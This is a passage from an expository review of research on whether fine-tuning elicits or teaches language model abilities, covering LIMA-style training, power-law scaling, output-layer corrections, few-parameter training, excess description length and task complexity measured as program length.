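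An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, independently reached a similar result with newer models and human raters. The raters accepted 84% of answers from Gemma-2-2B and 90% from Gemma-2-9B when the models were trained on responses alone. Including the instructions in training still helped with details. Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of the separate requirements in a set of complex prompts when trained with instructions, compared with 69% when trained on responses alone.

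An and colleagues also gave Llama-3.1-8B six tests of knowledge and reasoning. It averaged 59.9% before fine-tuning, 56.2% after training on full pairs and 54.1% after training on responses alone. Training made the model much more useful as an assistant but slightly lowered these scores, as one would expect if training mainly selected a way of responding.

Hewitt and colleagues then tried training data that gives a poor picture of what a general assistant should write. They fine-tuned models on a single task, with instructions included, and tested them on general requests. The table gives win rates against a model trained on LIMA:

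| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 374 short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 maths word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| LIMA's 1,030 responses, no instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |

A model fine-tuned only on poems answered in ordinary prose when asked how the US states got their names. Poems don't show a model how to explain place names, so this is strong evidence that the behaviour was already present in the pretrained model. The exception was chess: models fine-tuned on chess games answered almost everything with a list of moves. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because so many games open in the same few ways.

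Hewitt and colleagues also got some instruction following without training, by adjusting Llama-2-7B's token probabilities with three handwritten rules. The first steadily raises the chance of ending the response, the second penalizes repeated tokens, and the third raises or lowers the probabilities of 15 particular words by fixed amounts. The three rules together brought the win rate to 24.4%, and removing any one cut it to between 10% and 16%. The rules contain no facts and do not depend on the question. But the standard is low, and they consider only one of the three example responses they print really good.

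### Accuracy keeps rising with more examples

Almost all of the results so far rest on judgments of which response is better. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests with objectively correct answers instead. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on 100, 500, 1,000 and more examples of each task, up to the whole training set. They found that the score P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

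P = a × D^(1/b)

A larger b means that additional examples help less. These are the figures that their fitted curves imply for Llama-3-8B:

| Task | b | Score at 100 examples | Score at 1,000 examples | Effect of ten times more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 7.66 | 35.5% | 48.0% | × 1.35 |
| Questions that combine two facts | 7.77 | 20.9% | 28.1% | × 1.34 |
| Coding | 23.43 | 33.0% | 36.4% | × 1.10 |
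| Instructions with precise constraints, trained on similar ones | 11.90 | 45.7% | 55.5% | × 1.21 |
| The same test, trained on general instructions | 21.12 | 38.5% | 42.9% | × 1.12 |

The curves are approximate. In a separate comparison, the model trained on 1,000 two-fact questions scored 36% rather than 28%. With only 100 test questions, the gap could be partly chance. The power law also cannot hold indefinitely, because the maths curve would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples.

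Even so, the maths score does not level off at 1,000 examples. This need not contradict LIMA, because Raghavendra and colleagues showed that a preference test and an accuracy test can give opposite results for the same pair of models. They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. The maths-trained copy solved 46.5% of the test problems and the LIMA-trained copy 14.7%. When GPT-4o judged the same responses with the prompt from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA-trained copy on 84.4% of the problems and the maths-trained copy on 0.24%.

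Preference ratings and accuracy sometimes agree. On questions that combine two facts, such as which government post the star of a certain film held, the copy trained on that task won on both measures. But the maths result means that a plateau in ratings, like the one Zhou and colleagues found, cannot show that accuracy has stopped improving.

The two sides also disagree partly because they test different claims. Zhou and colleagues wrote that pretraining supplies "almost" all of a model's capabilities, and that a small set of examples is enough to tune it. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute to them the stronger claims that pretraining supplies all of a model's knowledge and that a few examples can saturate its performance. A thousand examples can be enough to produce a good general assistant and still leave a lot of room for improvement in mathematics. *Operationalising the Superficial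 Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) tries to make the hypothesis more precise by restating it in terms of program length.

Fine-tuning can add facts. Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 100 news events that happened after its pretraining data ended. The model's accuracy rose from 8% to 65% on the questions it had trained on, and from 12% to 37% on harder questions about the same events. This rules out the claim that all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, but almost all of it still could.

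It is less clear that the rising maths scores reflect teaching. Raghavendra and colleagues sorted the models' mistakes and found that formatting errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. They conclude that models can improve their reasoning after pretraining "or learn to apply it effectively". Learning to apply existing reasoning ability would be elicitation rather than teaching.

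An and colleagues' results suggest that elicitation accounts for much of the gain. Their untuned Llama-3.1-8B solved 55.7% of problems from the same maths test when the prompt included eight worked examples. Llama-3-8B solved only 46.5% after training on 1,000 problems, with no worked examples in the prompt. The comparison is rough because the model versions and test settings differ. But a base model that can solve over half the problems with a suitable prompt does not need to learn grade-school maths from fine-tuning. The power law shows that performance has not saturated, but it does not show how much of the improvement is new ability.

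### What a change to the output layer can carry

Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial by restricting what could change. A language model passes text through many layers, which combine information from different tokens to produce a result, h. A final output layer multiplies h by its weight matrix, W, to get a score for each possible next token, so the scores are Wh.

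Chen and colleagues froze all the earlier layers of a base model and trained only an addition ΔW to the output layer, so that the token scores became (W + ΔW)h, where W is the original output weights and h is the final hidden state. They trained ΔW to make the model's token probabilities match those of the aligned version as closely as possible. The modified model can favour different words in a given context, but its earlier layers process the preceding text exactly as before. They call whatever this captures "superficial knowledge".

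The table gives the performance gap recovered by the new output layer, counting the aligned version as full training:

| Model | Grade-school maths | Truthful and informative answers | Avoiding harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53% | 94% | 100% |
| Llama-2-13B | 62% | 67% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 25% | 74% | 93% |
| Qwen 3B | 38% | 74% | 100% |

It also eliminated toxic responses in all four models. For Llama-2-7B, the share of harmful requests that produced the most harmful kind of response fell from 66% to zero, the same as in the aligned version. The new output layer typically led the model to work through mathematics problems in steps. This was sometimes enough to reach the right answer, but in other cases, such as the $894 total, the model still miscalculated.

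A similar linear correction also restored most of a model's safety. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat in a way that raised its rate of harmful responses from zero to 96%. Adding a correction extracted from the original aligned model lowered the rate to 8%, with almost no change on a test of general knowledge. This suggests that refusing harmful requests depends largely on which response the model selects and only a little on new computation.

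Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on LIMA's examples raised its harmful response rate from 66% to 84%, while the URIAL prompt lowered it to 7%. Only 13 of LIMA's examples show an assistant declining a request, and nearly all the rest show it complying. Fine-tuning on a small dataset elicits the behaviour its examples demonstrate, which may not include everything its designers want.

The new output layer also recovered more of the maths gain than LIMA or URIAL did. The comparison favours the new layer, because Chen and colleagues trained it on questions from the same four datasets they used for testing. The output layer also has a separate row of weights for every token in the vocabulary, so changing it can alter many parameters even though it is only one layer.

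Chen and colleagues conclude that the rest of alignment involves deeper knowledge, particularly for reasoning. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) similarly argues that reasoning may be less superficial than earlier studies of alignment suggested. But deeper knowledge isn't necessarily new, because bringing out an ability the model already has might require changes in its earlier layers, for example to make it use a method of calculation that it otherwise applies only in certain contexts. The experiment shows where in the network the change has to happen, but not whether the ability existed before.

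### Newer base models

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, compared training datasets on a much larger scale. They fine-tuned 1,070 models from 12 base models, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, and reported results mainly for ten of the 12. Training on 1,000 examples from LIMA brought no substantial improvement over training on 1,000 from Alpaca or UltraChat, another general collection. The tests covered mathematics, coding and knowledge as well as instruction following, so this result does not directly contradict the human preferences in the original study, but it suggests that LIMA's careful selection matters less on broader tests.

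In Harada and colleagues' experiments, the best predictor of improvement was the probability the base model already assigned to the training text. It predicted gains better than how similar the training data and the test were in subject. This would make sense if fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing behaviour, though high-probability text may also just be cleaner and easier to learn from. They also found that going from 1,000 to 20,000 examples only slightly changed the probabilities the models assigned to text. This is compatible with the power laws, because small changes in those probabilities can still matter for accuracy.

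Repeating the older experiments on a current base model would test something slightly different, because many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and fine-tuning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) says the data for this stage often include instructions paired with responses, and *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that a growing number of mainstream models use such data. A recent base model that needs only a few examples to become an assistant may therefore have learned the behaviour from thousands of earlier ones. The behaviour would still be present before fine-tuning, but it would not have come from ordinary text alone. Hewitt and colleagues therefore included OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately put instruction data into its pretraining, and it gave much the same results as Llama-2-7B.

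Base models also differ in how close they are to acting as assistants. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) describes a few sample responses in which Qwen3 base models wrote organized, detailed answers, while Llama-3 base models often repeated themselves or echoed the prompt. Yet Chen and colleagues could not get URIAL to work on their Qwen model, which frequently ended its response without answering. How much prompting or training a base model needs therefore depends on the method as well as the model.

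*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) looked for attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that represent the task a prompt calls for. Base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B already had such heads, with effects on the output comparable to those in the instruction-tuned versions. The tuned versions had more of them for most tasks, but the two sets largely overlapped. This suggests that fine-tuning extended the base models' existing mechanisms for recognizing tasks.

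## Training a handful of parameters and counting the bits learned

Training only the output layer of Llama-2-7B still means adjusting about 131 million weights. If a base model already has an ability, adjusting far fewer should be enough, because training only has to supply the information that selects that ability. Researchers have tested this idea by limiting how many parameters training can change and by calculating how many bits a model learns from its examples.

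### Randomly chosen parameters

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The 50% figure is the best result for 10 to 100 parameters, so some tasks or models gained less.

A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, fits the relationship between the number of parameters and the share of the gap recovered. Because the numbers cover such a wide range, it is natural to plot them on a logarithmic scale. The curve then has the form

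g / (1 − g) = (N / N₅₀)ᵏ

where g is the share recovered, N is the number of trained parameters, N₅₀ is the number that recovers half of the gap and k sets how steep the curve is. For illustration, suppose that 100 parameters recover 50% and 10,000 recover 95%. Then k is about 0.64, and the formula gives:

| Trained parameters | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 50% |
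| 1,000 | 81% |
| 10,000 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 99% |

On a curve like this, the ability does not suddenly appear at any point. The number of parameters needed depends on the target share chosen, and the last few per cent require far more parameters than the first half.

The pattern held across task formats, subjects, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models. It also held when the models used more computation to answer. This is a useful check because longer reasoning can bring out latent abilities by itself, so it might have closed the gap without any training.

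The results are upper bounds on the minimum number of parameters. If training 100 random parameters recovers half of the gap, the minimum for that task is at most 100, but 20 might be enough with a better choice of parameters or a better training method. Researchers have since improved a model's mathematical reasoning by training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning.

The small numbers are good evidence of elicitation because a handful of parameters can hold very little information. At 32 bits each, ten parameters hold at most 320 bits, as much as 40 characters of plain text. That is enough to point to an ability the model already has, but not to describe a complicated one from scratch. Choosing the parameters at random strengthens this argument, because if the researchers had searched a billion weights for the most useful ten, the choice alone could have added nearly 30 bits per weight.

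The 95% figure is weaker evidence. By the same calculation, 10,000 parameters could hold up to 40,000 characters, enough for several thousand words of instructions. It is also unclear how much of the first half of the gap comes from learning the answer format. Ten parameters might be enough to make a model answer "4" instead of "A simple addition problem", and on some tests that would raise the score a lot.

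*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar restriction to look for unwanted tendencies rather than capabilities.

### Excess description length

The number of trained parameters limits how much a model can learn but doesn't measure how much it did learn. Excess description length (EDL), which Donoway and colleagues define, estimates that amount. EDL relies on a link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the correct label a probability of p, an ideal code based on the model's predictions can transmit that label in −log₂ p bits. A label with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit.

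The calculation has five steps:

1. Show the model the first input and record the cost of the correct label.
2. Train the model on that example.
3. Do the same for each remaining example, always recording the cost before training on it.
4. Add up the costs.
5. Finish training, measure the average cost of labels in a separate test set, and subtract that average once for each training example.

As a formula,

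EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L_test(θ*)

where θᵢ₋₁ is the model just before it trains on example i, ℓ is the cost of the label yᵢ given the input xᵢ, n is the number of examples, θ* is the final model and L_test is its average cost on the test set.

For example, suppose that four labels take 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits to encode, or 5 bits in total, and that the final model's test loss is 0.5 bits per label. Encoding four new labels with the final model would take 4 × 0.5 = 2 bits, so the EDL is 5 − 2 = 3 bits. The subtraction removes what the model still cannot predict. Without it, the total would keep growing with every new example, even after the model had stopped learning.

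Donoway and colleagues explain the measure with a story about Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a base model. Alice has fine-tuned hers and wants Bob to have the same result. She could send all the weights, which might take billions of bits. But if Bob already has the questions and they have agreed on every detail of the training, she can send only the answers. She compresses each one using the current model, Bob decodes it with his copy, and both train on it before moving to the next. As the model's predictions improve, later answers take fewer bits to send. The total number of bits Alice sends is the sum in step 4, and the EDL is the part of it that improves predictions about new questions.

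Only the first pass through the data adds to the sum, since Bob already has the answers for any later pass. Later passes can still raise the EDL by lowering the final model's test loss. If they lowered it to 0.25 bits in the example, the EDL would be 5 − 4 × 0.25 = 4 bits.

An older measure, surplus description length, subtracts the lowest loss that any model of the same type could reach, which researchers usually don't know. EDL can be calculated from only a training log and a test set. But a training run that fails to learn much also has a low EDL, so EDL means little without knowing how much performance improved.

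EDL can distinguish two models with the same scores before and after training. Suppose the loss of both models falls from 3 bits to 0.5 over six examples, with one model's losses being 3, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the other's 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0.5. The fast learner's EDL is 3 bits and the slow learner's is 9.5. If both were trained the same way, the natural explanation is that the fast learner already had more of what it needed.

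### One example or many concepts

Donoway and colleagues use simplified mathematical examples to work out what EDL should be in different situations. The simplest is training on random labels. If the n training labels are coin flips, each takes 1 bit to encode before the model trains on it. The final model might have memorized the whole training set, but new coin flips still take 1 bit each, so the EDL is n − n = 0.

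EDL counts only information that applies to new questions. Suppose a model is trained on the invented phone numbers of 100 people, then tested on the numbers of 100 others. Memorizing the training set takes about 3,300 bits, but the EDL would be close to zero, apart from whatever the model learned about the format of a phone number. A low EDL is therefore a sign of elicitation only if performance on new questions rose substantially.

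Elicitation can work with very few bits when one example rules out many possibilities. Suppose a model has eight equally likely ways of answering a type of question, and each gives a different answer. The first correct answer has a probability of 1/8, so encoding it takes 3 bits. That example identifies the right way of answering, so an ideal learner needs no bits to encode later answers. The EDL stays at 3 bits however many examples follow, so the EDL per example falls from 3 bits with one example to 0.03 with a hundred. The trained model still saves 3 bits on every future question.

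Mutual information is the average number of bits a label reveals about the rule behind the data. It can't exceed the label's entropy, which is at most 1 bit for a yes-or-no label. Donoway and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they say that a label with little entropy can still have high mutual information with the rule. A single surprising label can reveal more than 1 bit. If only one of eight equally likely rules predicts "yes", seeing "yes" reveals 3 bits. But "no" is seven times as likely and reveals only 0.19 bits, so the average is 0.54. The mistake matters little for the account of elicitation, because a training example for a language model is often a whole response, which can take hundreds of bits to encode.

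Teaching may involve many separate pieces of knowledge. In another toy model, a task has K equally common concepts, each example shows one of them at random, and seeing a concept once is enough to learn it. A label costs Δ more bits if its concept is unknown. The expected EDL after n examples is then approximately

KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)]

With few training examples, most test questions still involve concepts the model hasn't learned, so the final model is hardly better than the starting one, and subtracting its test loss removes nearly all of the total. As the model learns more concepts, each example contributes to a larger improvement, so the EDL per example rises. It peaks at about 1.79 examples per concept and then falls, because further examples mostly repeat known concepts. With 100 concepts, the peak is at about 179 examples, which cover about 83 of the concepts. Covering all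 100 takes 519 examples on average.

Many tasks also require a particular format, which a model usually learns before it learns anything harder. The table below shows EDL per example, in bits, for three cases. In the first column of results, the model learns from one example which of eight formats to use. In the second, it learns 100 concepts worth 1 bit each. The third combines the two.

| Examples | Choosing a format | Learning 100 concepts | Both |
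|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 179 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

When the model has to learn both the format and the concepts, the EDL per example falls, rises and falls again. Someone who stopped at 30 examples would see only the first fall and might conclude that the training had elicited the whole ability. With a more demanding format, there may be no rise at all. For these 100 concepts, if the first example supplied more than about 10.4 bits of information about the format, the EDL per example would fall throughout and show no sign of teaching.

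For this reason, Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

Even with the format removed, a falling curve does not prove elicitation. Suppose a model learns one invented phone number and is tested on that number with differently worded questions. The first example takes about 33 bits to encode and later ones take almost none, so the EDL per example falls just as it does when the model selects an existing ability, even though the model could not have known the number before. An initial rise is better evidence of teaching than a steady fall is of elicitation, because any task with only one or two new things to learn will also produce a fall.

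Researchers also need to test small enough datasets. The curve for 100 new concepts also falls after its peak, so a study that started at 200 examples would miss the rise.

In another toy model, each rule applies to only some inputs. A rule that saves 5 bits on 1% of questions saves about 0.05 bits per example on average. A model could therefore become much better at a narrow but important task while its EDL on a broad test hardly changes.

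### Measurements on language models

*Bits That Count* (2026) uses EDL to study fine-tuning on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In the cases the researchers classed as elicitation, a few bits from a single example were often enough to reach a large fraction of the model's maximum performance. Teaching a model to perform at a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

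The observed curves had the shapes that the toy models predict. Donoway and colleagues report that EDL per token fell steadily as the dataset grew in elicitation, but rose at first in teaching. The experiments used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. TinyStories-1B shares its name with a dataset of simple children's stories, and was presumably included as a model with little knowledge of arithmetic.

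When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, the EDL dropped to nearly zero, even though a model can train just as long on shuffled labels as on correct ones. So EDL depends on what a model can learn from the data, not just on the amount of training.

However, a task that took many bits may have been new to the model or just harder. The experiments described earlier distinguish these explanations because the researchers kept the target task the same but first taught the model a related skill, such as multiplication in another notation. This preliminary training reduced the information needed and changed the curve from one that rose at first to one that fell throughout. *Bits That Count* concludes that the patterns are causally linked to whether the model has relevant prior knowledge.

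This is the best evidence that EDL tracks the difference between elicitation and teaching. It shows that prior knowledge lowers a task's EDL, but not that a low EDL always means prior knowledge, since the phone number also has a low EDL. The earlier training also did not reduce the total amount the model had to learn, because the model still had to absorb the information about multiplication before the EDL measurement began.

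### How many bits fit into a parameter

Dividing EDL by the number of trained parameters can help predict when a small LoRA adapter will do worse than full fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues report that LoRA starts to fall behind at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter in elicitation, and at about 1 bit or more in teaching. The rank-one addition described earlier, which has 24,576 trained parameters, would therefore start to fall behind at roughly 250 to 2,500 bits in elicitation, and at roughly 25,000 bits or more in teaching.

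The obvious explanation for such a limit is that the adapter is full. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured how much an adapter can hold by training it to memorize random text. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The sequences had nothing in common, so the adapter could get better at predicting one only by memorizing it.

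On a very small model with 2.2 million weights, the LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with 3.95 when all the weights were trained. The smallest adapters on two Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trained parameter.

These figures make it plausible that the limit in teaching occurs because the adapter is full, since 1 bit per parameter is at least close to the storage capacity. They do not support the same explanation for elicitation. There the limit is 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter, which is 20 to 340 times lower than the capacity Tan and colleagues measured, so the adapter should still be almost empty. The comparison is loose, because memorizing random text is different from learning something that generalizes. A small adapter may have enough room for the information but be unable to change the model's processing in the way that full fine-tuning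 does. Donoway and colleagues say the theoretical reason for the thresholds is still an open question.

The number of parameters is an imperfect measure of capacity. Tan and colleagues compared adapters with about 37,000 parameters in different parts of the small model. Adapters in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, stored 3.06 bits per parameter, compared with 2.03 for those in the attention layers. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the feed-forward adapter stored more than four times as much per parameter as the attention adapter. Two experiments that each train 1,000 parameters may therefore allow very different amounts of learning.

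Tan and colleagues also attached adapters to a network that had received no pretraining. Once they let training adjust the overall scale of the outputs in both networks, a rank-16 adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the untrained network and 2.96 on a pretrained one. Pretraining therefore did not increase the amount of random text the adapter could store. If pretraining makes a difference in elicitation, it must be because each bit can accomplish more. For example, 3 bits can select one of eight abilities that the model already has.

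If each parameter still stores 2 to 4 bits when very few are trained, 100 parameters can store only 200 to 400 bits, rather than the theoretical maximum of 3,200. This makes the result with randomly chosen parameters more striking. But the smallest adapter that Tan and colleagues tested on random text had about 12,000 parameters, so the estimate extrapolates far below the range they tested.

### Training settings and other limits

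EDL depends on how a model learns as well as on what it starts with, so two training runs with the same starting point and final behaviour can have different EDLs. If a response has a starting probability of 0.001, encoding its first example takes about 10 bits. If training on that example makes the response certain, the EDL is 10 bits, the same as the KL divergence calculated earlier for this case. If each example only halves the bits needed for the next, the examples take 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the EDL approaches 20 bits.

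A low learning rate can also make elicitation look like teaching. With only a few examples, the weights may hardly move, so the model learns almost nothing from each one. A larger dataset means more training steps, so the EDL per example can rise even if the model already had the ability. Training for many passes, until performance on held-out data stops improving, makes this less likely. Donoway and colleagues advise keeping the training method fixed when comparing models or tasks, but the same learning rate may suit one model better than another.

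The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and a model absorbs information differently when it learns from its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues trained the same type of adapter on three-digit addition with SFT and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. At equal accuracy, the SFT adapter had stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples. The researchers also planted secret two-digit numbers in some training answers. The model stored 92% of the bits in these secrets with SFT but none with GRPO, since it rarely or never produced them by chance. A count of bits from SFT is therefore a poor guide to how many bits reinforcement learning needs for the same improvement.

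Small datasets also make EDL harder to estimate. The EDL from one training run is an estimate of an average over many possible datasets, and its uncertainty per example shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. The most interesting claims about elicitation involve one example or a handful, where the estimate is least certain. A single example may be unusually informative, so researchers need to repeat the measurement with different examples before they can say how many bits a model typically needs. The order of the examples also affects the result of a single run, but not the average.

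EDL does not show how a model improved. For example, a model might learn that the longest option in a multiple-choice test is usually correct. This shortcut would help it predict new labels from the same test, and the improvement would count towards its EDL. If the shortcut is easy to learn, the EDL will be low and may look like evidence that the model already knew the subject. Testing the model on questions where the shortcut fails would help to show whether it had relied on the shortcut.

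The toy models leave out much of what happens in real training. In them, a model learns each concept from a single example, and no concept helps with any other. Someone who can already subtract has much less to learn about long division, and the same is probably true of a model. A base model may have some of the concepts a task needs, lack others and be unreliable with the rest. Its EDL would then include both the bits needed to select existing abilities and the bits needed to learn new ones, and the total alone would not show how many went to each.

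## The shortest program that adapts a model to a task

A thousand examples, a few trained parameters or a good prompt can each be enough to adapt a base model, but it is hard to say which is the smallest change. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) compares them by turning each into a computer program that can use the model's weights. The program's length in bits measures how much information the adaptation adds.

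### Defining task complexity

The measure extends Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can print "01" over and over. A random string almost never has a program much shorter than the string itself (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*).

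Kolmogorov complexity concerns a single string, which the program must reproduce exactly. A task such as solving maths problems has many possible inputs, and a program can be useful without answering them all correctly. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore define a task by its possible inputs and outputs, the probability of each input and a rule for scoring outputs. In maths, a correct answer scores 1 and any other scores 0, so the average score is the accuracy.

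The complexity of a task T at a target score δ, given a model with weights θ, is

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : average score of P(x, θ) ≥ δ }

where P is a program and x is an input. C(T_δ), without θ, is the same quantity for programs that cannot use the model. Reaching 90% on grade-school maths without a model would presumably take a very long program, because it would have to interpret English and plan each solution. With a good model available, the program might only need to supply a prompt. The difference C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ) is the amount of information the model contains about the task at that score.

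Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, many useful tasks need a long program to reach a high score without the pretrained model, but only a short one with access to it.

### Why researchers can only find upper bounds

No method can calculate task complexity in general, because Kolmogorov complexity is a special case of it (a task with no input and only one correct output) and is uncomputable. Trying every program shorter than a known solution does not work, because some programs run forever and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will finish.

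Any program that works gives an upper bound on the complexity. If someone finds a 5,000-bit program that reaches 70%, the complexity at 70% is at most 5,000 bits. A long program is much less informative, because there may be a shorter one that nobody has found.

The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. In theory, changing the language changes it by at most a fixed amount, whatever the task, since a program in one language can include an interpreter for another. But that amount could be large compared with a program of a few thousand bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used Python and did not count the code of its libraries, including the ones that load and run language models. This is sensible for comparing methods, but it makes the exact lengths partly a matter of convention.

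### Prompts, training data and adapters as programs

The simplest programs contain a prompt, which they place before each question. Some prompts consisted only of solved examples, while others followed URIAL and also described the task. The researchers compressed each prompt using the model's predictions, so examples that the model predicts well add little to the program's length.

Other programs contain compressed training data and the code to fine-tune on it. Like Bob in the story about excess description length (EDL), they decompress each batch with the current model and train on it before moving to the next.

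A program can also store the weights of a trained adapter. The researchers used ordinary LoRA, at 16 bits per weight, and a variant called Bayesian-LoRA, which learns how many weights to use and how precisely to store them.

Only the final program counts towards the length. The researchers could train an adapter on all 395,000 maths examples in their dataset, then discard the examples and count only the adapter. A program's length therefore measures how much data someone would have to send to a person who already has the model, not how much work it took to find the program.

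For each program length, the researchers looked for the highest score any of their programs reached. Prompts generally did best at the shortest lengths, training data in the middle and adapters at the longest. This makes sense because prompts take few bits but can hold only as many examples as fit in the graphics processor's memory, while an adapter that covers every layer has a high minimum size. The smallest such adapter that Tan and colleagues attached to Qwen2.5-1.5B had 1.15 million parameters, which would take about 18 million bits at 16 bits each.

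Better ways of storing adapters could change the order. Tan and colleagues measured 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter, so 16 bits per weight may be about five to eight times as many bits as necessary. Much smaller adapters might also work. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* recovered up to half of the performance gap with 100 trained parameters or fewer, which would take at most 1,600 bits plus the code. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not try adapters that small.

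The researchers also tried combining two of the methods. They fine-tuned on a small set of examples, recorded how each batch changed the weights, and then trained one number per layer and batch to scale those changes. The program had to store only the examples and these numbers, but it did no better than the simpler programs. They say they cannot tell whether this is because their bounds are already tight or because this combination was a poor one.

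### How short the programs were

The study used SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B as base models. Most experiments used each model as it was at the end of the first stage of pretraining, before midtraining. Recent base models have already seen many instructions and responses, and using these earlier checkpoints avoids much of that problem.

The unadapted models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of grade-school maths problems. A 4,358-bit program, or about 545 bytes, brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a measure of how closely the wording matches a reference translation.

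Most of the 4,358-bit program is probably code. The researchers' prompting scripts appear to take 3,704 bits, so if the program used a prompt, the compressed prompt took about 650 bits. The whole program is no longer than a paragraph of plain text. That is far too short to contain the English and arithmetic that most of the problems require, so the program must rely on abilities that Olmo3-32B already had.

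A program roughly 275 times as long, at about 1.2 million bits, raised the maths score only from 72.2% to 78.4%, and the longest programs did not do substantially better. This limit may come from the training methods rather than the base model, because SmolLM3, about a tenth of the size, scored 82.8% after its developers' own post-training (all the training that turns a base model into an assistant).

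Instruction following took far more bits. It was measured with IFEval, which tests whether responses obey rules a computer can check, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding commas. All three models reached their best scores with programs of a little over 10 million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes. That is enough to store about 200,000 words of plain text, so a program of this length could teach a model a great deal. But a much shorter program might achieve most of the improvement. IFEval is also narrower than the judgments of helpfulness in the LIMA study, since a model can be a good general assistant and still use a comma when told not to.

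### Random, pretrained and post-trained models

The researchers repeated the maths and instruction-following experiments on SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B at different stages of training. They also tried networks of the same design with random weights. With random weights, the best program for Olmo3-7B scored 1.1% on maths and 26.6% on instruction following. (A model can obey a rule against commas without writing anything sensible.) These are the figures for pretrained models:

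| Model and task | Best score | Length at which the score stopped improving |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, maths | 67.6% | 5 million bits (0.6 MB) |
| Olmo3-7B, instruction following | 68.5% | 25 million bits (3.1 MB) |
| SmolLM3, maths | 58.4% | 50 billion bits (6.2 GB) |

The maths result for Olmo3-7B is good evidence that pretraining mattered, because the random network had access to the same training data and learned almost nothing from it. For Codex, however, starting from a pretrained model made no difference to final performance. The amount of data probably explains the difference. Codex trained on 100 billion tokens of code, which is enough to learn programming from scratch, whereas a few hundred thousand maths problems are not enough to learn English and arithmetic.

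Pretraining can also make a model easier to adapt without improving its performance before adaptation. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned OLMo-1B at several points during its pretraining. On some tasks, including summarizing news and judging whether one sentence follows from another, the model's score with four examples in the prompt stayed flat throughout pretraining. But they found that further pretraining could improve a model in ways that showed only after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning helped most on tasks where the base model had shown no ability. A score taken before adaptation can therefore miss progress that a curve of program length against performance would show.

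SmolLM3 has about 3 billion weights, and storing all of them at 16 bits each takes 48 billion bits. Its 50-billion-bit program therefore evidently contains a complete fine-tuned copy of the model and could replace the pretrained weights altogether. A program that long can't show whether the pretrained model already had the ability, so it isn't evidence that some abilities are present but extremely hard to bring out.

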